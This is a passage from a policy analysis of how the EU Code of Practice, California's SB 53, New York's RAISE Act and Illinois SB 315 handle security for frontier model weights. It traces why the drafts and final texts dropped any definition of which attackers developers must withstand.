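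The chairs' wish for flexibility is better documented. In all three drafts, they included a principle that the Code should be "future-proof" and suggested achieving this by referring to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and consensus standards. RAND's 2024 report is a fixed document, so it fits that principle poorly. When the March draft came out, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reported that the chairs stressed balancing clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves.

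But the chairs had the same principle in December and March, when they named SL3, so it cannot by itself explain why they later removed the level. They also held that measures should be specific enough for developers to understand how to meet them, which favours naming a level. And the final text still contains details that are likely to become outdated sooner than a description of an attacker, such as a particular protocol for controlling access to networks and a type of chip for storing encryption keys. If the chairs wanted flexibility, they applied it more to the attacker's strength than to the techniques. They let developers replace the techniques, but the March draft had also allowed an equivalent to SL3.

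The "legal constraints" may have mattered too. The March draft protected algorithmic insights, training data and training code, whereas the July commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure, the two things that Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act mentions. The chairs apparently narrowed the list of protected assets to bring it closer to the Act, perhaps because a code that helps companies comply with a law should not add duties to it. That reason explains the removal of SL3 less well, because a minimum level would only have defined the "adequate" protection that the Act already required.

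Not all civil society groups found the March draft demanding. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considered it a useful compliance tool rather than a means of "robustly raising the bar on safety and security". The institute was assessing the whole draft and may not have had SL3 in mind. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, was more favourable about the final version, crediting it with turning the Act's general requirements into "concrete standards". That description fits Appendix 4, but it fits the Security Goal less well because the goal leaves the most important choice to the developer.

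The available evidence does not settle which of these causes mattered most. The chairs' writing supports flexibility more than any other cause, and lobbying fits the timing at least as well as flexibility does, but nobody has linked either one to the decision to remove SL3.

### Secrecy, expertise and the ease of revision

The drafts weaken the claim that secrecy prevents lawmakers from describing attackers. The chairs published a description of the attacker twice and took the level from a public report. They did see a need for confidentiality about defences, and in the December draft they told developers to leave security details out of their public documents if including them would make the measures less effective. American nuclear law combines publication and secrecy in a similar way.

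Secrecy may still be part of the explanation. The chairs were more specific about criminals and insiders than about states, as one would expect if classified information made drafters cautious. But cost would also produce this pattern, because SL4 and SL5 are much harder to reach than SL3.

The EU's limited powers over national security did not stop the chairs from also referring to "state-level adversaries", though they named no country. The phrase is missing from the final measure, which mentions states only in the word "non-state". Diplomatic caution might explain the omission, but the phrase was in the same sentence as SL4 and may have been dropped along with it.

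The effect of expertise is harder to assess. The experts named an attacker level about two months after they began work, whereas the EU's legislators had negotiated for more than two years without proposing one. This suggests that expertise helps, but the experts also had RAND's full report and a mandate to supply detail, and the legislators had neither. From December 2024, a legislator without technical training could have copied the attacker wording from a public EU document, much as SB 1047's drafters had copied theirs from NIST. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for why a later bill would omit an attacker level, unless its drafters did not know that the Code existed.

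Legislators could reply that a code is easier to change than a statute. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases, and few legislatures could promise to amend a law that often. But the difference is limited, because signatories have to agree to an update before it applies to them, so a developer could refuse a stricter level. Ease of revision also wasn't enough to keep SL3 in the Code. The chairs could have set that level in July 2025 and proposed a different one in 2027, but they left the choice to the developers.

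## California's SB 53 requires disclosure and names no attacker, 2025

California enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law, on September 29, 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider advanced persistent threats when protecting their models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of their security and follow it, but does not describe any class of attacker.

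### What a developer has to publish

The main duties fall on any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. It must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. *SB 53* (2025), the September 11 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. One is the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

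SB 53's phrase "internal or external parties" covers insiders, whom SB 1047's security clause did not mention. But every thief is either internal or external, so the phrase does not help a developer decide whether to plan for a dishonest employee, a criminal gang or an intelligence service. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 does not require developers to say which attackers their security is meant to stop.

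A developer may still voluntarily specify which attackers it aims to withstand. Its framework must describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company that had already defined a Security Goal under the EU's Code could copy that goal into its Californian framework.

A developer that named an attacker in its framework would then have to withstand that attacker, because the state can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply with a framework. A failure to withstand RAND's OC4 attacker is easier to prove than a failure to provide "robust" security, so the law gives developers a reason not to specify an attacker.

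### How the security clause entered the bill

In spring 2025, SB 53 contained no security duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 27 text, *SB 53* (2025), describes protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The committee reported no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

Wiener amended the bill in the Assembly on July 8 to add safety and security duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the text in its July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The amended bill would have required developers to describe "in specific detail" their cybersecurity practices and how they secured unreleased model weights. It defined a model weight but did not define an attacker.

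Wiener and two of the sponsors had spent most of 2024 defending SB 1047, which defined sophisticated attackers, so they must have known that such definitions existed when they left the definition out of SB 53.

The drafters more plausibly copied from a different source. In their letter to the committee, the sponsors said some of the required disclosures, including the one on cybersecurity policies, "directly mirror recommendations in the Report", meaning the June 2025 report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had convened after his veto. If the drafters built the clause from a list of things to disclose instead of from SB 1047, they could have left out any mention of an attacker without discussing it. However, the sponsors were describing the clause's subject and did not say they had copied its wording.

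The evidence for why the kind of duty changed is much better. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The sponsors wrote that it required companies to be transparent about their approaches instead of prescribing technical standards. In September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) described the bill to senators as requiring publication "rather than dictating safety standards". The Assembly's floor analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), repeated the committee's sentence about standards.

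The bill's sponsors and staff in both houses made these statements while the legislature was considering the text. The statements show that the choice of disclosure over substantive duties was deliberate, but they do not explain why the required disclosures leave out attackers.

The committee's amendments show that a disclosure law can require something similar. Its staff had noticed that developers judge their models against capability thresholds. Google, for example, had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. The staff argued that published thresholds would give outside experts a benchmark for checking developers' claims. Wiener agreed to require developers to publish the thresholds they set for themselves, how they would test for them, and what they would do when a model reached one.

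SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, which was controversial. In July the committee also took up this subject, but asked only that developers disclose whether they could do so.

The legislature could have treated attackers the same way, by asking developers which ones their security was meant to stop. Neither the committee's analyses nor the letters they reprint contain this proposal. The preference for disclosure therefore explains why California dropped the duty to protect models against sophisticated attackers, but only partly why it dropped the description of those attackers.

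### The Working Group's argument for disclosure

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the Working Group. Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 quoted their report at length.

The Working Group's argument starts from the claim that frontier developers have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", a statement that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. The group compared developers with tobacco companies, whose internal research on the dangers of smoking was not public. If AI developers publish what they know, legislators can base later rules on evidence. Companies may also improve their practices, because competitors and the public would notice if they fell behind. This argument suited a bill that needed Newsom's signature,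 since he had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis.

The group was more cautious about disclosing security information. It wrote that companies can publish general details about their models' risks "without undermining security", but that "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities should be disclosed carefully". The people who can fix a vulnerability should hear about it before the public does.

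The group also cited growing evidence that AI could enable hacking and biological attacks. That passage is about people who use a model to cause harm, who may not be the people who steal one. None of the passages quoted in the legislature's analyses ranks attackers or discusses whether developers should publish which ones they prepare for. But staff and lobbyists chose those passages for arguments mostly about other matters, so the quotations are poor evidence of what the group thought about attackers.

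To address obsolescence, the group recommended that thresholds be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", mainly with regard to which models and developers a law should cover. The same reasoning supports having a description of attackers that an agency can update rather than having none.

The case for disclosure is weaker for security than for most other AI risks. Outside researchers can test a released model to see whether its developer described its capabilities accurately, but they cannot test the developer's defences without its permission. The developer can also redact technical details from its disclosures. Competition over safety depends on people noticing failures, but a developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, and may not announce the theft if it does.

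The Working Group called transparency "not sufficient without a broader ecosystem to complement it" and recommended assessments by independent third parties. In July the committee amended SB 53 to require annual independent audits starting in 2030.

### What changed between July and September

The legislature weakened several provisions related to security during the summer.

| | March 27 | July, with the committee's amendments | September 5, the text that became law |
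|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | No duty | Describe "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" it |
| Attackers | None | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Theft of weights | No duty to report | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days if death or bodily injury results |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
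| Highest penalty on developers | None for security | $10 million | $1 million |

The audit requirement was removed first, according to the successive bill summaries on CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *SB 53* (2025). Audits could have made developers' security descriptions more specific, because the auditor would have had to report any part of a developer's protocol that was too unclear to check, as well as whether the developer had followed it. If a protocol said only that the company "maintains strong protections for its weights," the auditor could have reported that sentence as impossible to check. The company might then have specified an attacker, or at least a list of measures, without the state choosing either.

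The September 5 amendments replaced the requirement to describe each subject "in specific detail" with a requirement to describe how the developer "approaches" it. The July wording would probably have required a developer to explain where it keeps its weights, who can access them and how it prevents copying. A developer can argue that the final wording requires only a general account of its security programme.

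The change to incident reporting may matter more. The July text required developers to tell the attorney general about any unauthorised access to model weights, even if it caused no harm. The final law requires them to report such access to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them for its own research, that provision would not require the developer to report the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

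This limits the evidence the law can produce. A legislature choosing an attacker tier in a few years would benefit from knowing who had tried to steal weights, how, and which defences had failed. California will learn about few of these cases through mandatory reports, even though its legislators justified the law largely as a way to collect evidence.

### What the companies asked for

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They included removing audits, simplifying disclosures, narrowing incident reports and lowering the penalty. None of the listed changes removed a description of an attacker, because the July text did not contain one.

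The legislature's documents show that in July a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce quoted the cybersecurity clause and argued that detailed descriptions would help attackers. The coalition compared them to a bank publishing the positions of its cameras and the routines of its guards, and asked for "a level of generality". The September text was more general, as the coalition had asked. The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association then wrote that they appreciated the change in "the level of detail required".

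This is stronger evidence of lobbying than the timing of amendments to SB 1047 or the EU's Code. The companies' representatives objected to the specific clause, the legislature changed it, and staff said the changes responded to opponents, which shows that lobbying made California's security wording more general. But the coalition objected to the publication of defences, and its letter does not mention descriptions of attackers.

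The coalition had a reasonable point, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But the July text already let developers redact whatever they needed to for their cybersecurity. A statement that security should stop a criminal syndicate would also reveal much less than a detailed account, though it might show more capable attackers that the company had not prepared for them.

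The legislature could have avoided that problem by having developers report confidentially which attackers they had chosen to withstand. The final law similarly requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of another sensitive subject, the risks from using their models internally.

The coalition also argued that a developer should not have to keep using a safeguard named in its published protocol when a better one becomes available. This is the usual argument for technology-neutral drafting, which concerns techniques, not attackers.

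As with SB 1047, opponents complained about both too much detail and too little. Chamber of Progress warned that malicious actors could exploit published weaknesses, and also objected that the definition of catastrophic risk lacked "clear and objective thresholds". It did not ask for a clearer description of the attackers developers should prepare for.

Anthropic supported the bill. In the letter that the committee reprinted in September, it praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the requirements would formalise what it and other developers already did. It did not mention model weights or theft. OpenAI and Meta appear on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents, so the lists do not show what either company wanted. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update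 their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared in print less than a week before the hearing.

Lobbying could still have influenced the bill earlier. Wiener had just lost SB 1047 to a veto after many technology companies and associations opposed it, and his next bill at first imposed no security duty. The one he added in July required only disclosure. He may have concluded that another substantive duty would meet the same opposition, in which case the companies would have influenced the text without lobbying again.

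That account fits the order of events, but so does the one Wiener and the sponsors gave, that they were implementing the Working Group's recommendations. Neither account suggests that anyone objected to the attacker definition itself, and the 2024 committee analyses and veto message contain no such objection. The definition probably disappeared because the duty it was part of was removed.

### Redactions and room for federal rules

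SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These provisions show that legislators considered some security information too sensitive to publish. They also make secrecy a less convincing explanation for why the law names no attacker. The legislature could have required a developer to state in the full document which attackers it plans to withstand, and let it redact the sensitive parts from the public version. The developer's security staff would have chosen the attackers, so no legislator would have needed a classified briefing.

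Other provisions defer to the federal government. Under the July text, federal law would override SB 53 where the two conflicted, as would a developer's contract with a federal agency if it strictly conflicted with the bill. The final law does not count harm from lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules or guidance as a substitute if they are at least as strict as California's. Committee staff thought this might lead to a national standard for reporting incidents.

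This suggests some deference to the federal government, but it is weak evidence that California left out the attacker for that reason. Federal law can override state law whether or not a bill says so, and the staff discussed designation in connection with incident reports, not the security of weights. None of the committee analyses describes foreign espionage as a matter for the federal government alone. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's "potential national security implications".

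People on both sides of the debate referred to hostile states. In July the committee's staff wrote that "state sponsored actors" could use AI to attack power grids. In September the trade associations demanded "ironclad safeguards" to protect the confidential reports that developers would send to the Office of Emergency Services from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". The law requires the office to take "all necessary precautions" with those reports, so it does not specify which attackers the state must withstand either.

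A shortage of expertise may have made disclosure more attractive. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained the need for whistleblowers by writing that most government bodies "lack the specialized expertise" to evaluate advanced AI systems without inside information. A state that doubts its ability to judge developers also has good reason to require disclosure from them.

The explanation is less convincing for computer security. As the Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted, the Office of Emergency Services already housed the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state government's cybersecurity work. Its staff may not have known how to protect model weights from an intelligence service, but they were an obvious group to ask. SB 53 gives the centre no role in advising developers on which attackers to expect.

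### Whether a developer could promise almost nothing

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed SB 53 as a first step but argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law sets no minimum for what companies promise. ARI wrote that a large developer could comply while announcing, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The committee staff's phrase "whether and how" supports this reading. ARI contrasted SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature had passed, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections.

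A large company would probably write that it uses access controls, encryption and monitoring in line with industry practice, rather than publish a statement as damaging as the one in ARI's example. A reader could not tell from that description whether the company was prepared only for amateurs or for a foreign intelligence service.

The sponsors' July letter gives a partial answer, although they wrote it before the bill became law and not in response to ARI. They pointed out that companies had already made voluntary commitments to manage these risks, and that the bill would require developers to publish their protocols and follow them. It would also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The sponsors presented the light burden as an advantage, calling the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic added that without the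 law, developers might weaken their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

ARI objected that a developer can escape an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new framework. The developer cannot weaken its framework secretly, because the law requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it can still weaken it. If the original framework never specified an attacker, the developer could also prepare for less capable attackers without revising the framework.

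The sponsors' answer is therefore strongest when a company makes precise promises. Suppose a developer publicly commits to withstanding ten experienced criminals with a $1 million budget, and a smaller group then steals its weights because the developer never installed a defence it had promised. The attorney general would have a specific commitment to enforce. If the developer had promised only "industry-standard" security, the attorney general would first have to establish what that meant. The final law also excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes but makes vague claims even harder to challenge.

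ARI wanted a federal law that would let agencies set standards, including minimum safety measures based on companies' best practices. An agency with that power could turn one developer's voluntary description of its attackers into a requirement for all developers. SB 53 gives no California agency that power. Newsom, who signed it, said the law "does a little, not enough", according to ARI.

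## New York rewrites its bill and Illinois legislates, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. That version required developers to prepare for "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after the legislature agreed to replace most of its text. The replacement refers to "internal or external parties", as SB 53 does. Illinois enacted a law based on the same template in July 2026.

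### The clause the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before deploying such a model, a company had to write, publish and implement a "safety and security protocol" describing "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for the models it controlled. If successfully implemented, these protections had to "appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorized access to, or misuse of, the frontier models" leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes an AI model committed without meaningful human intervention.

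The clause required developers to describe their protections, and those protections had to be reasonable for the document to count as a protocol. If a company had prepared only for lone opportunists with $10,000, the attorney general could have argued that its protocol ignored sophisticated attackers, and could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation.

The bill did not define "sophisticated". Its drafters had probably worked from California's SB 1047. *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, names SB 1047 as the bill's inspiration. Both bills require administrative, technical and physical protections, and both mention sophisticated actors. New York's list of reportable incidents also repeats the dangers to model weights in SB 1047's first version, from theft to "inadvertent release". But SB 1047 referred to "advanced persistent threats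 or other sophisticated actors" and defined advanced persistent threats. The New York drafters kept only "sophisticated actors", which SB 1047 had left undefined.

This shortening happened before the bill reached the legislature. The first text the New York State Senate printed, in March 2025, already had the June wording about attackers, and so did a later version, 6953-A. These drafts therefore contained no definition for companies to object to. The drafters may have just wanted a short bill, since the version that passed is under five pages long.

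### What legislators cut before the vote

In June, the legislature kept the attacker wording but weakened several provisions that could have made it more useful. The New York State Senate's 6953-A had required each protocol to state its requirements with enough "detail and specificity" for the developer or a third party to check easily whether the developer had followed them. It had also required an independent auditor to check compliance every year. The text that passed contained neither requirement.

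The earlier version also required a company to have a protocol, including its security section, before training a model that would bring it under the law. The June text required the protocol only before deployment, which included the company's own use of the model but not training or testing. A thief can copy weights during training, so a company's first frontier model might have gone months without the law's protection.

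| | New York, 6953-A | New York, passed June 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 | Illinois, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Describe "reasonable" protections that "appropriately reduce" risk | The same | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its practices | Describe how the developer "approaches" its practices |
| Attackers | "Sophisticated actors" | The same | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" |
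| Theft of weights | Report within 72 hours if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same | Report within 72 hours if it results in death or bodily injury | The same as New York's amended law |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, an article from a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the legislature dropped audits just as California's Working Group was recommending them. It also reports a reason for cutting the whistleblower section: Bores thought the state's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in it. A drafter could likewise think it unnecessary to specify attackers, because a duty of reasonable security arguably includes considering capable ones. But Bores was explaining only the whistleblower provisions, and the legislature left "sophisticated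 actors" in the bill.

### The governor's counter-proposal

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a chapter amendment, a later law that changes the bill on terms agreed with the legislature. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a complete rewrite of the bill, nearly identical to California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature did not accept California's text.

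The governor's opening offer explains the loss of the attacker wording better than any objection to that wording would. The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), replaces the whole article that the RAISE Act had added to state law. The new article requires large developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This clause is the same as California's except for the start of the sentence.

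The new clause omits "including by sophisticated actors", the reference to misuse, and the requirements that protections be "reasonable" and "appropriately reduce the risk". But it explicitly covers insiders, and it applies to unreleased weights, so a large developer's duty can begin before it deploys a model. The company that had prepared only for lone opportunists could now comply by describing those defences in detail and maintaining them. The duty to describe became stricter in some respects, but the law no longer gives the attorney general a standard for judging whether the defences are good enough.

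Hochul wanted changes because the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as she wrote in her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is unusual evidence because it shows a governor objecting to general wording in a frontier AI law. If she had wanted more specificity about security, she could have asked the legislature to define sophisticated actors or to adopt an attacker tier.

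The amendment also made the law more specific by giving developers a list of ten subjects to write about, which is easier to follow than a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo's promise of published frameworks with "standardized criteria to promote transparency". Hochul's complaint therefore explains why she preferred a list of disclosures to a general standard, but not why the cybersecurity item leaves out the kind of attacker, since adding one would have made the list more specific.

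In the amendment's findings, the legislature supported the choice of disclosure, calling for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and stating an intent "to create more transparency". It also expressed hope that developers would take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. It adopted these findings after Hochul had set the terms, so they are better evidence of the agreed purpose than of what the sponsors originally wanted.

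### What the sponsors won back

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated changes to Hochul's draft. According to Route Fifty, the two sides reached a stalemate at first, then agreed to give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the 15 days in California's law. Developers would also have to report when they reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. The state would create an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law.

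Two wording changes directly affected how much developers must disclose about security. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, whereas California requires them only to describe how it "approaches" each one. Trade associations had asked for a more general clause in California and welcomed the result. New York's sponsors partly reversed that concession a few months later, which shows that they were reading the California text closely enough to bargain over single words.

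They might therefore have asked to restore "sophisticated actors", which would have added three words to the clause. Either they did not ask or Hochul refused. According to Route Fifty, the main provisions they failed to save were a ban on releasing unsafe models and the use of computing costs instead of revenue to decide which companies the law covers. Using computing costs would have brought in developers with little revenue, including some in China. They may have seen a short phrase about attackers as a minor loss by comparison.

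The sponsors celebrated the outcome. Bores told Route Fifty that they had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a New York State Senate press release from both sponsors, presents fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations as an improvement on California's law, though the bill they had passed in June allowed $30 million. The release also lists "cybersecurity to prevent model theft" among the subjects of developers' plans, so the sponsors still regarded theft as the danger the clause addressed. It does not mention the change in how the law describes thieves.

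### What companies wanted

In the same press release, the sponsors accuse technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of having "spent millions attempting to kill or water down its safety requirements". Gounardes said they were "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". The two politicians were describing their opponents, and their claims do not establish which companies asked for which changes. The claims are consistent with the outcome, since the governor proposed a weaker text and most of it became law.

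In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the trade group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy and creating clearer expectations for companies operating across state lines". If the laws match, a company that has written a framework for California can reuse much of it in New York, so industry has a reason to want uniform wording even if it doesn't dislike any particular clause.

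That interest can remove a description of attackers even if nobody argues against the description. Once the governor had started from SB 53, someone had to defend every departure from California's text, and the sponsors had limited bargaining power. Lobbying may therefore have shortened the security clause indirectly, by making California's law the starting point. Neither Tech:NYC's reason nor the sponsors' accusations support the claim that companies opposed the words "sophisticated actors".

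New York also gives companies fewer occasions to object clause by clause in public. Critics complained that the legislature had rushed the RAISE Act and held no public hearing. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary defending the bill, replied that the bill had been public for months, that legislators had debated it on the floor and that New York bills do not normally get public hearings. Even if the procedure was normal, it produces a thinner public record than California's, where committee staff quote letters from supporters and opponents. Letters sent to Hochul's office between June and December would be the best evidence of whether anyone asked her to remove the attacker wording.

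### A sponsor with a technical background

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, has a technical background, so the bill is a good test of whether legislators leave out attackers because they do not understand security. If that is the reason, his bill should include more detail about attackers than other bills do. It included slightly more than SB 53, since every version up to June 2025 mentioned sophisticated actors and SB 53 never did. But it included less than SB 1047, which a legislator without Bores's background had written a year earlier.

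The rest of the bill makes ignorance an even less likely reason for the omission. Its drafters anticipated "knowledge distillation", in which a company uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. They defined the technique and covered distilled models whose computing cost exceeded $5 million. They could surely have defined a sophisticated attacker too, or copied a definition from SB 1047. The distillation provision also counts against technology neutrality as the reason, because it ties the law to a training technique that may change sooner than the difference between a criminal gang and an intelligence service.

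Bores may still have lacked confidence about which attacker to choose, because expertise in AI does not imply expertise in espionage. He also did not write the bill alone. But someone who doubted the choice could have kept SB 1047's definition, which did not require choosing between tiers.

After the Senate vote, Gounardes compared the bill with seat belts and airbags and called it a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). He was making a political argument that the bill as a whole was moderate, which does little to explain why the security clause used "reasonable" as its legal standard. His comparison also concerns accidents, in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. An explanation of the attacker wording would most likely appear in the sponsors' memos and the floor debates.

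Neither secrecy nor diplomacy explains the change in wording. The sponsors had described capable attackers without naming a country or relying on classified information. Their June bill also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so a state official could have asked about sensitive defences in confidence.

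### How the Department of Financial Services could add detail

New York's amended law no longer describes attackers, but it creates an office that could describe them in regulations. The bill that passed in June gave no agency a general power to make rules, so judges would have had to decide what "sophisticated" meant. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, authorises the new office to adopt regulations "as needed" to implement it. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California, where the agency overseeing SB 53 has no such broad power.

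The department is also a plausible choice for the job. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine say it has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade. The banks and insurers it regulates face well-organised thieves, so its staff should be familiar with attackers who have time and money. They may know less about protecting model weights from an intelligence service.

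The office could most easily begin with disclosure. The law lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, and gives the example of requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. The office could require each large developer to state the most capable attacker its security is meant to stop, using RAND's categories or its own description. The office would then have a specific claim to check and compare with other developers' claims.

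As in California, developers may redact sensitive details from the documents they publish, and the office could collect the full statement separately. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the state's public records law but does not mention other security filings, so the office would need another legal ground for withholding those.

A minimum attacker tier would be harder to justify under the present law. The office can make rules to implement the Act, but the Act requires developers to describe and follow their practices and does not require a particular level of security. A company ordered to withstand OC4 attackers could argue that the office had invented a new duty. The office could answer that the legislature wanted developers to take care in proportion to the risks, but the legislature said so in the findings, which impose no obligation by themselves.

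On May 15, 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill that would give the office a clearer power. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consider industry best practices, national and international standards, and the laws of other jurisdictions. It could therefore look at the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers must define the attackers they intend to stop. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to its page on the New York State Senate's website.

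S10456, Gounardes's bill, does not mention attackers either, but its lack of detail fits the technology-neutral explanation. It would have an expert office write the standards and would require an annual review to account for scientific and technical change. Congress used a similar arrangement for nuclear security, although it eventually listed characteristics of attackers that the regulator had to consider. S10456 would let the office decide whether to describe attackers at all.

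The office may have little evidence for that decision. From 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents and any recommended changes to the law. But, as in California, a theft of weights counts as such an incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The June 2025 text would have required a report if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

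### Illinois uses California's clause

The Illinois law, SB 315, has the least original security wording of the three. The version the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to describe how they approach "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". An earlier Illinois General Assembly amendment to the bill has the same clause. Under the signed law, frameworks must cover the protection of unreleased weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

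Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of both. The introductory words of the security clause show that it comes from California. They use California's "approaches", whereas New York's amended law uses "handles" and requires detail. The Illinois drafters therefore used the weaker of the two available models for security, but they followed New York in giving developers 72 hours to report incidents.

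SB 315 also draws on older material. It requires an annual independent audit, in language very close to the provision that New York dropped in June 2025. Both texts require large developers to "annually retain a third party", starting on a fixed date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Both also require a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The New York version with that provision, 6953-A, also contained the phrase "sophisticated actors".

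Someone who took the audit requirement directly from 6953-A would have had the attacker wording in the same document. That does not prove the Illinois drafters considered and rejected the wording, since SB 1047 had also required audits and the audit language may have reached Illinois through another bill. The structure of the laws suggests a simpler explanation for the omission. A drafter could add an audit section to SB 53's list of disclosures without changing the list, but the attacker phrase was part of a definition of reasonable protections that Illinois did not use.

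The audits could still reveal something about the attackers developers prepare for. From 2028, auditors will have access to unredacted frameworks and will report whether a developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. An auditor could check a promise to withstand a particular attacker, but a promise to use encryption and limit access would not show which attackers those defences would stop. Unlike California's July 2025 text, SB 315 does not list vagueness among the things an auditor must report.

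A competing bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as meeting some of its duties if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. That article provides for codes of practice, so a developer choosing this route could have brought the EU's Security Goal into Illinois law without the legislature having to specify any attackers itself. The provision shows that at least one drafter in Illinois knew of the European requirements, but not that the drafter knew they specified which attackers developers must withstand.

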